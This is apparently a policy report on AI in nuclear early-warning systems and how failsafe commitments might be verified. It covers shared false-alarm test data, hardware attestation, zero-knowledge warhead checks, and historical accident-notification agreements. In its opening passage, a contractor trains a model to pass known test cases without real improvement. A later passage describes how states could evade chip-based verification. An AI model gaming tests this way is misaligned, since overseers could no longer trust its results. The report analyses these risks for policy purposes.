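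The British officials in London saw merit in a shared P5 glossary of terms, principles and best practices. The P5 could add a set of imaginary warning data based on the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. The data would have to use invented sensors so that no state revealed how its own worked. Each state could adapt the cases to its own equipment, test its AI in private and keep the results secret. Each state would also need some unpublished cases, because a contractor could train a model to pass the shared ones without making it better at recognising a new kind of false alarm.

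## Which failsafe commitments could be verified?

If a state tests its warning software against a shared set of false alarms but keeps the results secret, its rivals cannot tell whether it ran the tests. Arms control agreements usually address such doubts through verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping its commitments. Governments developed verification methods for missiles, ships and bombers, and most of these methods do not work for software.

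### Why software is harder to check than missiles

A missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia had 2,893 deployed warheads between them when they last exchanged data under New START, the treaty that limited their strategic weapons until February 2026. The treaty did not count tactical weapons or warheads in storage. Earlier agreements also concentrated on missiles and bombers, partly because their numbers are a reasonable guide to how many warheads a country can deliver.

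A computer that waits for an officer's approval before sending a launch order looks the same from the outside as one that sends the order by itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the same problem in data centres. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how highly the uranium is enriched, but permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would distinguish them.

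Software is also easy to copy and change. An inspector who finds a safe program on one computer learns nothing about the version on another. Technicians could replace the approved program minutes after the inspector left and restore it before the next visit. Cheating on a missile limit is harder, because a state would have to hide the missiles and probably a factory.

An inspector who had the whole program and knew that nobody would change it might still be unable to predict what a machine-learning model would do in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

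### When inspection helps the enemy

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the inspection needed to detect cheating often also shows the inspectors how to attack. They call this the transparency–security trade-off, and use it to explain why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though both could save money by doing so and enough inspection would catch anyone who cheated.

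In their model, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it had learned. In a hypothetical case where inspectors must visit 30 sites a year to deter cheating and would learn enough for a successful attack by visiting 50, any number of visits from 30 to 49 would work. If they learned enough after only 10 visits, no agreement would be possible.

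Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the years of work in the shipyards. They failed to limit air and land forces, which were easier to expand in secret. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Iraq is a more extreme example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

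To confirm that a person approves every launch, inspectors would have to learn who that person is, where they would be in a war, how the order travels and who takes over if the leaders die. An enemy planning to prevent retaliation would need the same information, so disclosing it would be dangerous, especially for states with few command posts.

*Dual Use Deception* finds that the difficulty of controlling a technology depends on how its civilian and military uses are related. Warning software runs on computers much like civilian ones, so outsiders can learn little about it without intrusive inspection. Many American command systems also serve conventional forces, so an inspection would expose those forces too.

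Governments do not agree on what NC3 includes. According to Su and colleagues, in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces. An agreement to open "NC3" to inspectors would therefore expose much more in the United States than in China.

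Better-designed inspections sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile-related site in either country at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself. The negotiations succeeded in 1987 after both sides accepted narrower inspections. American officials had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. But American intelligence infiltrated the international inspection teams in Iraq, and any nuclear-armed state would take that into account before admitting outsiders to a command post.

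### Why states wait

Secrecy also delays negotiations. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026) argues that states hide new technologies to prevent copying, so they also cannot see how far their rivals have got. A state that believes it is ahead sees little reason to accept limits. By the time it discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually already emerging or in use. Early limits appeal mainly to a state that expects its lead to be short.

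A government that thought its AI for nuclear warning was years ahead would expect to give up an advantage by agreeing to limits, but it might be wrong about the lead.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted in November 2026 that states want to keep their options open while adopting a technology, but it considers such obstacles overstated. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now could still influence systems that will keep changing for years. Because much of the technology is commercial, some standards and testing methods are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing classified programmes. This is a good argument that there is still time to agree on rules, but it does not make compliance easier to verify.

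### What a rival could observe

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The American think tank CNAS (2022) also saw potential in rules for specific uses of military AI, though it considered a ban on all military AI infeasible. Specific rules make violations easier to define, but a rival still has to detect them.

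| Commitment | What a rival could observe | What would reveal cheating | What inspection would cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated launch | Published law and doctrine; crews taking part in exercises | A defector, a leaked design or a test without a crew | Very high: the route and format of launch orders |
| A person authorises every use | Published rules and leaders' statements | A leaked procedure | Very high: who can give the order, and from where |
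| One warning channel free of machine learning | Radars and satellites, but not their software | Procurement records, an insider or the same false alarm in both channels | High: what the sensors cannot see |
| New tests after every software update | Almost nothing | An insider, or a failure that testing should have prevented | High: current faults and test results |
| Coded locks on all weapons | Official descriptions of equipment and training | A defector, or a weapon armed without a code | High: the design of the lock and the weapon |
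| Warheads stored apart from missiles | Storage sites and guarded convoys | Warheads moving to missile bases in peacetime | Moderate: the number and location of weapons |
| A review every five years | The announcement, the budget and the reviewers' names | A missed date, or a named reviewer who denies taking part | Low for the fact of the review, very high for its findings |
| Prompt notice of an accident | The notice, radiation readings and satellite images | Signs of an accident that the state did not report | Low to moderate: the location and type of weapon |

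The rules that do most to prevent a mistaken launch are among the hardest to check. If a state's two warning channels shared a component, for example, a rival might not find out until both had given the same false alarm, and then only if it learned of the alarm.

Seeing a system in operation is not always enough either, since American intelligence tracked the 1984 test of Perimeter without at first understanding it.

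Storing warheads separately from missiles is easier to observe because it involves physical objects, but a missile in a sealed canister could already have its warhead attached. Accidents also vary in how easy they are to detect. Spain could hardly have missed the contamination at Palomares in 1966, but a fire that staff put out inside an underground store might leave nothing visible in satellite images.

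Saltini and Pan treat the difficulty of verifying fixed design rules as another reason to prefer their limit on the yearly risk of accidental launch. Their limit may be better engineering than a fixed rule, but it would be even harder to verify, because a rival could check a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000,000 only by examining every part of the system that might fail.

### Demonstrations, exercises and laws

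A state could build a demonstration warning centre and let foreign officers watch its staff reject a false attack reported by software. This would prove that the state knew how to build such a centre, but not that its real one worked the same way, and the hosts could coach the staff beforehand.

Observers at a real exercise would learn more, because an armed force that trained hundreds of people in a false procedure would lose practice in the real one and risk a leak. But a system can have different settings for peace and war. Soviet commanders had to switch Perimeter on, so observers at an ordinary exercise might have seen only human decisions. Observers might also learn how quickly the force reacts, which would help an enemy.

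Joint tests on dummy systems would reveal less about each state's real systems. Experts from two rival states could build a small imitation warning network, feed it the shared false alarms, and try to make its AI component fail. Both sides would learn which designs work without exposing their own. The experts could also agree on what counts as a convincing test, which any later verification would require. The tests would not show whether either state had installed the safer design.

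Published law adds domestic checks. If a law requires a human decision before any launch, an officer has grounds to refuse a contrary order, and a legislator can ask about compliance. These checks are much stronger in a country with independent courts and a free press, but they can fail even there. For decades, the United States had arrangements for commanders to retaliate without the president, and the public knew little about them. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements more easily with each other than with closed ones, so published law would probably reassure Britain about France more than it would reassure the United States about China.

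Personnel exchanges could help verify commitments on training and fault reporting. An officer who spent a month at a foreign staff college might notice whether students learned to question a computer's assessment. But the host would suspect the officer of spying, quite possibly with reason, and keep the officer away from working command posts.

After a failsafe review, a government could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the fingerprint, but changing one letter of the report would change the fingerprint completely. If the government declassified the report thirty years later, anyone could confirm that it had not been altered. A government could still publish the fingerprint of a worthless report, though it would know that historians might one day read the report.

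### Verifying a warhead without revealing its design

Future disarmament treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner will not let them look inside. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), an ideal method must pass every real warhead, catch every fake and reveal nothing else about the object.

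One approach compares the object with a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from deployed missiles. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the design. Suppose neutrons passing through the golden copy would create 300 bubbles in one detector and 700 in another. Before the test, the owner secretly puts 700 bubbles in the first and 300 in the second. A genuine warhead would then bring these and all the other detectors to about 1,000, whatever its design, while a fake would produce uneven totals.

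The owner could try to cheat by preparing detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the golden copy and which on the object. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of this method in an experiment.

Both sides must also trust the equipment. The owner fears that it secretly records the design, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to approve fakes. Kowitt and colleagues built a device that both might accept. It fires pulses of neutrons at an object and measures when they arrive on the other side. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and therefore speeds, so a shortage of arrivals at certain times reveals the isotope. A complete record of arrival times could reveal the design too, so the device counts only neutrons that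 arrive within time windows agreed in advance, and displays the total on a row of lights. A uranium foil of secret thickness keeps the inspectors from using the totals to work out the design.

The researchers used highly enriched uranium plates in place of a real warhead and depleted uranium plates as the fake, and the device could distinguish them. They built its circuit from about 500 ordinary electrical components, such as resistors and transistors, only 15 of which handle the sensitive raw signal. Inspectors could X-ray the components or take samples apart. The researchers avoided digital chips because their parts are too small to X-ray, so nobody can rule out a hidden function. They acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping.

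### Could the same idea work for software?

Cryptographers developed "zero-knowledge" proofs for computing before physicists applied them to warheads, so the mathematics is easy to apply to software. In principle, a state could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its warning program and prove, without revealing the code, that the program with that fingerprint had passed an agreed test.

The difficulty is proving that the program inspectors have verified is the one in use. A warhead they examine is itself the object the treaty covers, and it cannot return to a missile once they have watched its destruction, whereas a verified program might never run in a command post. To detect a substitution, inspectors would have to examine a working command computer chosen at random, and states refuse to give that access. Inspectors would also have to establish that no other computer could send a launch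 order, which they cannot do by testing just one.

Hardware attestation is meant to let a distant inspector check that a particular machine started the approved program. A protected part of the machine's chip calculates a fingerprint of the program as it starts and signs it with a secret key. If the chip is secure, this addresses the problem of changes after an inspection, because the inspector can ask for a new signature at any time.

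Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine this method with five others: devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. They think the six methods could eventually provide largely independent checks on large AI projects. It will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until engineers solve several hard problems.

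Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they note that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. A program that classifies missile launches might run on a handful of chips in a bunker. It would use too little power to stand out, and inspectors could not count on a whistleblower because so few people might know about it. Chip-based checks and traffic monitors might still work at that scale, but the state would have to let foreigners verify equipment inside its command system.

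Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a drone whose chip proves to other states that the drone needs a human decision before it attacks. They call the idea speculative, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes claims about military systems in similar terms. The owner could stop the verification at any moment or replace the chip when war began. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check.

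Their plan for protecting the supply of chips also shows why small systems are difficult. They suggest testing 1 in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent.

If it had tampered with only 10, which might be enough for a command post, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Inspectors would have to test a far larger share of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade verification.

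Aarne and Petrie also describe a device that has two security chips, one from each rival bloc, and shuts down if their results differ. This might be acceptable in a data centre, but in a nuclear command system it could let an enemy block retaliation, so no government is likely to install it.

The warhead research suggests a more modest approach, putting the human decision into simple hardware. A state could require every launch order to pass through a switch that two people have to turn by hand. The switch would be built from parts large enough to X-ray, and foreign experts could examine a spare without seeing any software. They could not rule out a second wire that bypassed the switch, but the state's own reviewers could look for one.

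### Does cheating mainly harm the cheater?

Some supporters of failsafe measures, such as the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, believe verification is unnecessary. On this view, a state that secretly neglects the locks on its nuclear weapons is the most likely victim of any resulting explosion, so its rivals can rely on its self-interest to make it comply.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states can do without inspections if their own intelligence gathering is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. A state usually gains much less by neglecting a safeguard than by breaking a missile limit, so weaker monitoring should be enough for failsafe commitments.

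The earlier example of two states can put a number on this. Each gains 5 units a year if both keep their safeguards, while a secret cheat gains 10 a year until its rival finds out, and nothing afterwards. With future gains discounted as before, keeping the promise is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 units in total. With a yearly chance of detection *p*, cheating is worth:

10 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *p*)).

This falls to 50 when *p* is about 11 per cent, so a rival needs only a small chance of detecting the cheating each year. But if cheating brought 40 units a year, perhaps because a faster launch system gave the state a military advantage, the rival would need a 78 per cent chance each year.

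Even 11 per cent may be hard to achieve. At that rate, cheating would go undetected for nine years on average, about the time between the Perimeter test in 1984 and Blair's public description of the system in 1993. Blair's interviews with Russian insiders would hardly have been possible before the Soviet Union collapsed.

States have the strongest self-interest in keeping commitments about safety devices inside their own warheads. Removing a weaklink does not make a missile faster or more accurate, and a resulting accident would probably happen on the state's own territory. A state that conducts a sham failsafe review also deprives itself of the findings. Rivals can therefore reasonably accept these commitments even though they cannot check them.

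Self-interest is a much weaker reason to follow rules that slow down or restrict a launch. A state that secretly stopped waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack would gain time if the attack were real, while its rival would be the target of any mistaken launch. The temptation to cheat would grow in a crisis, when minutes matter more and foreign observers have probably gone home. Self-interest can also fail to ensure compliance within a government. A contractor who skips a test after a software update saves money immediately, while the whole country bears the risk.

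An unverified commitment is more dangerous if a rival relies on it. Suppose one state keeps fewer submarines at sea because it believes the other would never launch on a single warning. If that belief is false, the first state has made itself more vulnerable and gained nothing. Before accepting an unverified commitment, a government could ask whether it would regret keeping its side if it later learned that its rival had cheated. It might well regret having reduced its forces, but it would not regret having made its warheads safer or carried out a thorough review.

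## What did earlier agreements on accidents and incidents achieve?

Since 1971, the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accident Measures Agreement, has committed Washington and Moscow to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Compliance is not verified. The two countries also set up hotlines, rules for announcing missile tests and a code of conduct for warships. India and Pakistan later adopted several of these measures, which were tested when India accidentally launched a missile in March 2022.

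### The Accident Measures Agreement

The agreement was a by-product of the first talks on limiting strategic weapons. According to the State Department's account, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), early sessions showed that both sides worried about accidental war. The delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline.

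According to Alberque, Pomper and colleagues' *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), the two governments wanted different things. The Soviet side asked for safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by other countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans asked for notice of nuclear accidents, interference with warning systems, and missile launches towards the other country. The final text contains the safeguards and the notices but no restrictions on forces. According to the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), the White House decided to conclude it as an executive agreement, so it did not need the Senate's approval.

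Article 1 requires each state to maintain and improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary", which makes each government the judge of its own compliance. The agreement sets no minimum standard, requires no review and gives neither side a right to ask what the other has done. Article 1 also covers only accidental and unauthorised use, not mistaken use, so a state could comply with it while its warning software became less reliable.

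The agreement addresses false warnings through communication instead. Each state must tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, or if an unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation. This duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each state must also announce any planned launch of a missile that will fly beyond its territory in the other's direction.

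In 1976 the two governments added a protocol that gave each of six kinds of emergency a short code. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) includes the protocol's text.

| Code | Emergency | Purpose of the message |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation | To inform the other side |
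| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems | To request an urgent explanation |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | To request an urgent explanation |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, which may stray abroad | To prevent a misunderstanding |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misread the other side's actions | To request an urgent explanation |
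| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the other side might misread the sender's actions | To prevent a misunderstanding |

Each capital already had the full text behind every code, so nobody had to draft or translate it in an emergency. Without the codes, a short message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, but the Americans usually needed about ten minutes to translate a reply. Even an exchange that fast could be too slow. On 3 October 1979, an American warning system falsely reported a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, wondered afterwards how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

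The protocol itself seems to have been secret until 2013. Duty officers could still use the codes, but a secret agreement could not influence what other nuclear-armed states expected of one another.

### Two tests of the duty to notify

The training-tape alarm of 9 November 1979 was the kind of event the agreement might have covered. A few days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Jimmy Carter a complaint warning of "extreme danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Brezhnev referred to "reports" of the alarm, which suggests that Moscow had not learned of it from Washington.

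American officials focused on the politics. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the complaint the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. His memorandum does not mention the 1971 agreement. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told NATO allies about the incident, partly because the Soviet Union might use the incident to disrupt an upcoming decision on missiles in Europe (Vance, 1979, *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*).

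The United States may not have broken the agreement. American officers had recognised the alarm as false within minutes, and their government could argue that the alarm had never created a risk of war. But the Soviet government had learned that American forces had gone on alert, and it needed an explanation whether or not the agreement required one.

Seven years later, the Soviet government was much more forthcoming. In October 1986, a fire broke out on K-219, a Soviet nuclear missile submarine, in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Ronald Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The submarine later sank. The minutes of that day's meeting of the Politburo (1986), the Soviet leadership, record Gorbachev saying that Reagan had thanked them for the information.

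The Soviet leaders were less open about the details. A deputy defence minister told them that corrosion would eventually release radioactivity, though only in limited amounts that would not reach the surface. Gorbachev still wanted the announcement to state that there was no threat of contamination. A duty to notify can therefore produce a prompt but incomplete message.

The 1971 agreement may have had little to do with Soviet openness. Reagan and Gorbachev were about to meet in Iceland, and Soviet secrecy after the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 had been damaging. Reagan (1986) wrote in *Diary Entry*, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The National Security Archive (2016) also attributes the quick notice to the lessons of Chernobyl.

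### Still in force

The 1971 Accident Measures Agreement has no expiry date, and Alberque and colleagues still describe its duties in the present tense. When New START expired in February 2026, the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START’s Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* warned that Washington and Moscow would have no bilateral nuclear arms control agreement left. The 1971 agreement is not arms control in this sense because it limits no weapons. That has probably helped it survive, since neither side would gain military freedom by leaving.

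The agreement also allows the two governments to consult each other and discuss amendments, so they could discuss AI in warning systems without first negotiating a new treaty.

France and Britain made similar agreements with the Soviet Union, but without the duty to announce missile launches. The French version, the *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1976), consists of two identical letters exchanged by the foreign ministers. Alberque and colleagues list only one other agreement of this kind, between India and Pakistan. China, North Korea and Israel have no such agreements.

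### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

Most of these emergency messages were to travel over the hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union had set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, their leaders had relied on ordinary diplomatic channels, and the Stanley Center (2020) describes their exchanges as slow and sometimes confused. The first hotline had two teleprinter links, one of them a backup. According to the Crypto Museum, its cipher machines came from a Norwegian company that both sides considered neutral, so neither had to show the other its encryption equipment.

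The hotline's achievements are hard to judge because presidents have disclosed few of its uses. By 1977 the only publicly acknowledged exchanges were those during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, and the Department of Defense described later use as infrequent. It also reported that the Soviet leader gave messages immediate attention. Other governments evidently saw some value in the idea, since Alberque and colleagues list 17 hotlines established between 1963 and 2024. The Washington Examiner reported that the United States and Russia agreed in February 2026 to restart military communications.

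Unlike a hotline, which is mainly for crises, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange routine messages every day. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the idea to a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents. Events in 1983 strengthened the senators' case. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the satellites Petrov was monitoring gave a false alarm, and Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. But the 1987 agreement was narrower than the senators' plan. It set up offices in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry to exchange the notices that other treaties required.

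The staff test the line every two hours and can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's direct link to the Russian military was down, so the State Department used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the 1995 launch of a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had informed the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the officers who operated the warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and senior commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike.

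The comparison makes the centres look more effective than the evidence can show. Relations between Washington and Moscow were good in 2001, and Russia might well have understood the American alert without a message. In 1995 the notice got lost inside the Russian government, and a notice sent through a centre could have been lost there too, although the Russian centre is at least part of the defence ministry. Gottemoeller, who was the chief US negotiator of New START, and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence on whether the centres have prevented escalation.

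The centres have been durable. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US centre sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891. These made up about two-fifths of all its messages. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and it expired three years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The American and Russian centres now have far fewer notices to exchange, though they still notify each other of missile launches.

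### Warships and missile tests

In the 1960s, the growing Soviet navy began to challenge American ships far from Soviet shores. Crews harassed each other, and Soviet ships pushed against American ones or shone lights at their bridges. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* near Norway. Formal talks on an Incidents at Sea Agreement began in October 1971 and took less than seven months.

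The agreement bans specific dangerous behaviour and gives ships signals for explaining what they are doing. The two sides must also give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, report incidents directly to each other, and meet every year to discuss how the rules are working.

Naval historians generally credit the agreement with making dangerous encounters less common, though the easing of tensions in the 1970s probably contributed. Captains have good reason to follow it, because a collision endangers both crews and the other ship can photograph a violation. Officers can then raise the violation at the annual meeting without a public dispute. The agreement remained in place in 2026, although such meetings are hard to hold when relations are as bad as they have been since 2022.

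Missile tests created a different risk. On 14 March 1980, American sensors detected launches from near the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that officers called an emergency conference to assess the threat. Advance notice of the launches would have given them something to compare with the missile's track.

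The rules before 1988 had gaps. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 1971 agreement covered only launches towards the other country, while the 1972 naval agreement required warnings about hazards at sea but did not require the governments to say that the hazard was a missile. In 1988 the two governments agreed to announce every launch of a strategic ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance and to give the launch and impact areas. The text, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), also reaffirms the 1971 and 1972 agreements.

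This agreement still operates, and Alberque and colleagues consider it a model of how technical cooperation can survive extreme political tension. It requires very little of either side, because a government planning a test has already chosen the date and target area. Its rival will probably detect the launch anyway, and will notice immediately if it was not announced.

Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009. China has refused to make one with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering, but it did notify Washington before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. The Hague Code of Conduct, which includes launch notices, has 145 member states, but China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined.

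### The warning centre that never opened

In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share information from their warning systems. The Norwegian rocket had shown how dangerous a misunderstanding could be, and Russia's satellite network had deteriorated since the Soviet collapse. Officers from the two countries had already watched for missile launches together in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case computers failed when the date changed.

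The permanent centre never opened, and a related plan for more detailed launch notices also failed. Alberque and colleagues attribute both failures to disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust.

Of all these arrangements, the centre would have been the most useful against errors in AI warning systems. A rival's sensors and software are unlikely to share hidden faults with one's own, so they could independently confirm or contradict an alarm. But a leader who feared a Russian attack would have to decide whether to believe Russian data. Sharing data could also reveal gaps in each country's sensors.

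### India, Pakistan and the missile of March 2022

India and Pakistan made their first nuclear agreement in 1988, ten years before both openly tested weapons. It followed reports that India might attack Pakistani nuclear facilities, and it prohibits either state from damaging the other's nuclear facilities. The two governments have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, even when relations were very bad. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) notes that the lists are probably incomplete and that it is unclear whether the agreement covers cyberattacks.

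Since 2005 each state has had to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days before a five-day launch window. It must also keep launch sites at least 40 kilometres from the border and impact areas at least 70 kilometres away. Cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power, are exempt.

The 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents most resembles the Accident Measures Agreement. It requires each state to take organisational and technical measures against accidents with its nuclear weapons, and to inform the other immediately if an accident could cause fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. Neither country has reported such an accident, so nobody knows whether the duty to inform would work. The Stimson Center treated these agreements as current in 2024, but the two governments had not held talks on nuclear risks for about a decade.

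On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. It carried no nuclear warhead, so the 2007 agreement did not apply. The 2005 agreement did not apply either, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. The two countries had a hotline between their foreign secretaries, the senior officials in their foreign ministries, but the Indian foreign secretary did not call. India publicly acknowledged the accident on 11 March, after Pakistan announced that a missile had entered its airspace.

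The Stimson Center argues that Pakistan would have been better prepared if the 2005 agreement had covered cruise missile tests. This is doubtful, because India blamed a malfunction during routine maintenance and had no test to announce. The American–Soviet code ATOM 444 would have suited this case much better, since it was meant for a missile without a nuclear weapon that strayed abroad. A message would probably have arrived too late to warn Pakistan, but it could have prevented two days of uncertainty, which might have been very dangerous in a crisis.

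A rule like ATOM 444 would not have guaranteed a message, because it leaves the sender to judge whether one is necessary. An official deciding whether to admit an embarrassing mistake may wait for more information or for permission. Gottemoeller and Zhukov stress that governments authorise their risk reduction centres' routine notices in advance, so nobody has to persuade a minister to call. A similar rule for accidents could have let an Indian duty officer alert a Pakistani counterpart as soon as the missile was launched.

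### What suits AI

The agreements that lasted are narrow, and both sides benefit from them even when they distrust each other. Military staff or technical specialists carry out much of the work, so it can continue when political leaders are not speaking. These features would suit an agreement on AI too. The main difficulty would be deciding what event should trigger a message to the other side.

An AI error may not be obvious even to the state that made it, whereas both sides can usually recognize a missile launch or a collision at sea. If a language model's mistaken summary reached nuclear planners without being labelled as AI output, nobody would know there was an AI incident to report. Investigators might also need months to find out whether software caused a false alarm. States with a duty to report "AI failures" would therefore report them late, if at all. The 1971 agreement is a better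 model for the trigger, because it covers "unexplained" incidents and does not require the sender to know the cause.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the naval one, under which states would share information about their deployment of military systems that use machine learning. This could work well for drones and uncrewed ships because their movements are visible. The two sides could agree on safe distances and signals, then discuss violations at an annual meeting. A drone's operator may be unable to explain why it turned towards a ship, but both sides would know that it had. They would have no such shared evidence of what warning software in a bunker had done.

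The old codes would be a better starting point for warning systems. Rivals could add a code for a false alarm that had raised the alert level of nuclear forces, whether or not AI caused the alarm. The sender would have to admit that its warning system had malfunctioned, which an enemy might see as an opportunity. Washington and Moscow accepted a similar risk in 1971, when they agreed to report signs of interference with their warning systems.

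AI warning software could also use launch notices directly. It could compare each missile track with the launches that other states had announced, so officers would not depend on a foreign ministry to forward the message, as they did in 1995. But an attacker could announce a test to disguise a strike. A state would therefore need to keep tracking every announced missile and have the software alert an officer if one left its expected path.

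## Have unverified norms held among nuclear states?

Since 1991, nuclear-armed states have made several promises that nobody could fully check, and the results have varied widely. They have promised to withdraw short-range weapons, stop aiming missiles at each other and refrain from test explosions, and five of them have agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought. A failsafe norm would also be hard to check, because it would mostly concern warheads, command posts and software, where a rival can see very little. The agreements on missile launches and incidents at sea, by contrast, mostly concern events that the other side can see.

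### How norms spread and decay

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard of behaviour, though many proposed norms never get past this stage. If enough governments accept the standard, others follow quickly, often to win their peers' approval. Finally, officials take the standard for granted and obey it almost automatically. After more than eighty years of campaigning, twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

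Norms rarely start to spread rapidly until about a third of states have accepted them. A third of the nine nuclear-armed states is three, and the P3 could be those three. But Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. All nine are critical to a failsafe norm, since an accident in any of them could start a nuclear war. A norm confined to the P3 would still make their three arsenals safer.

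Clear and specific norms tend to do better than complex ones. Professions also help to sustain norms, because training teaches people what to value most. This could matter a great deal for norms that other states cannot verify. For example, an officer trained to distrust a single sensor may keep doing so after diplomatic talks end.

Norms can decay when governments break them without attracting much criticism, or gradually redefine what counts as a breach. An unverified norm can also decay if each government comes to believe the others are secretly cheating.

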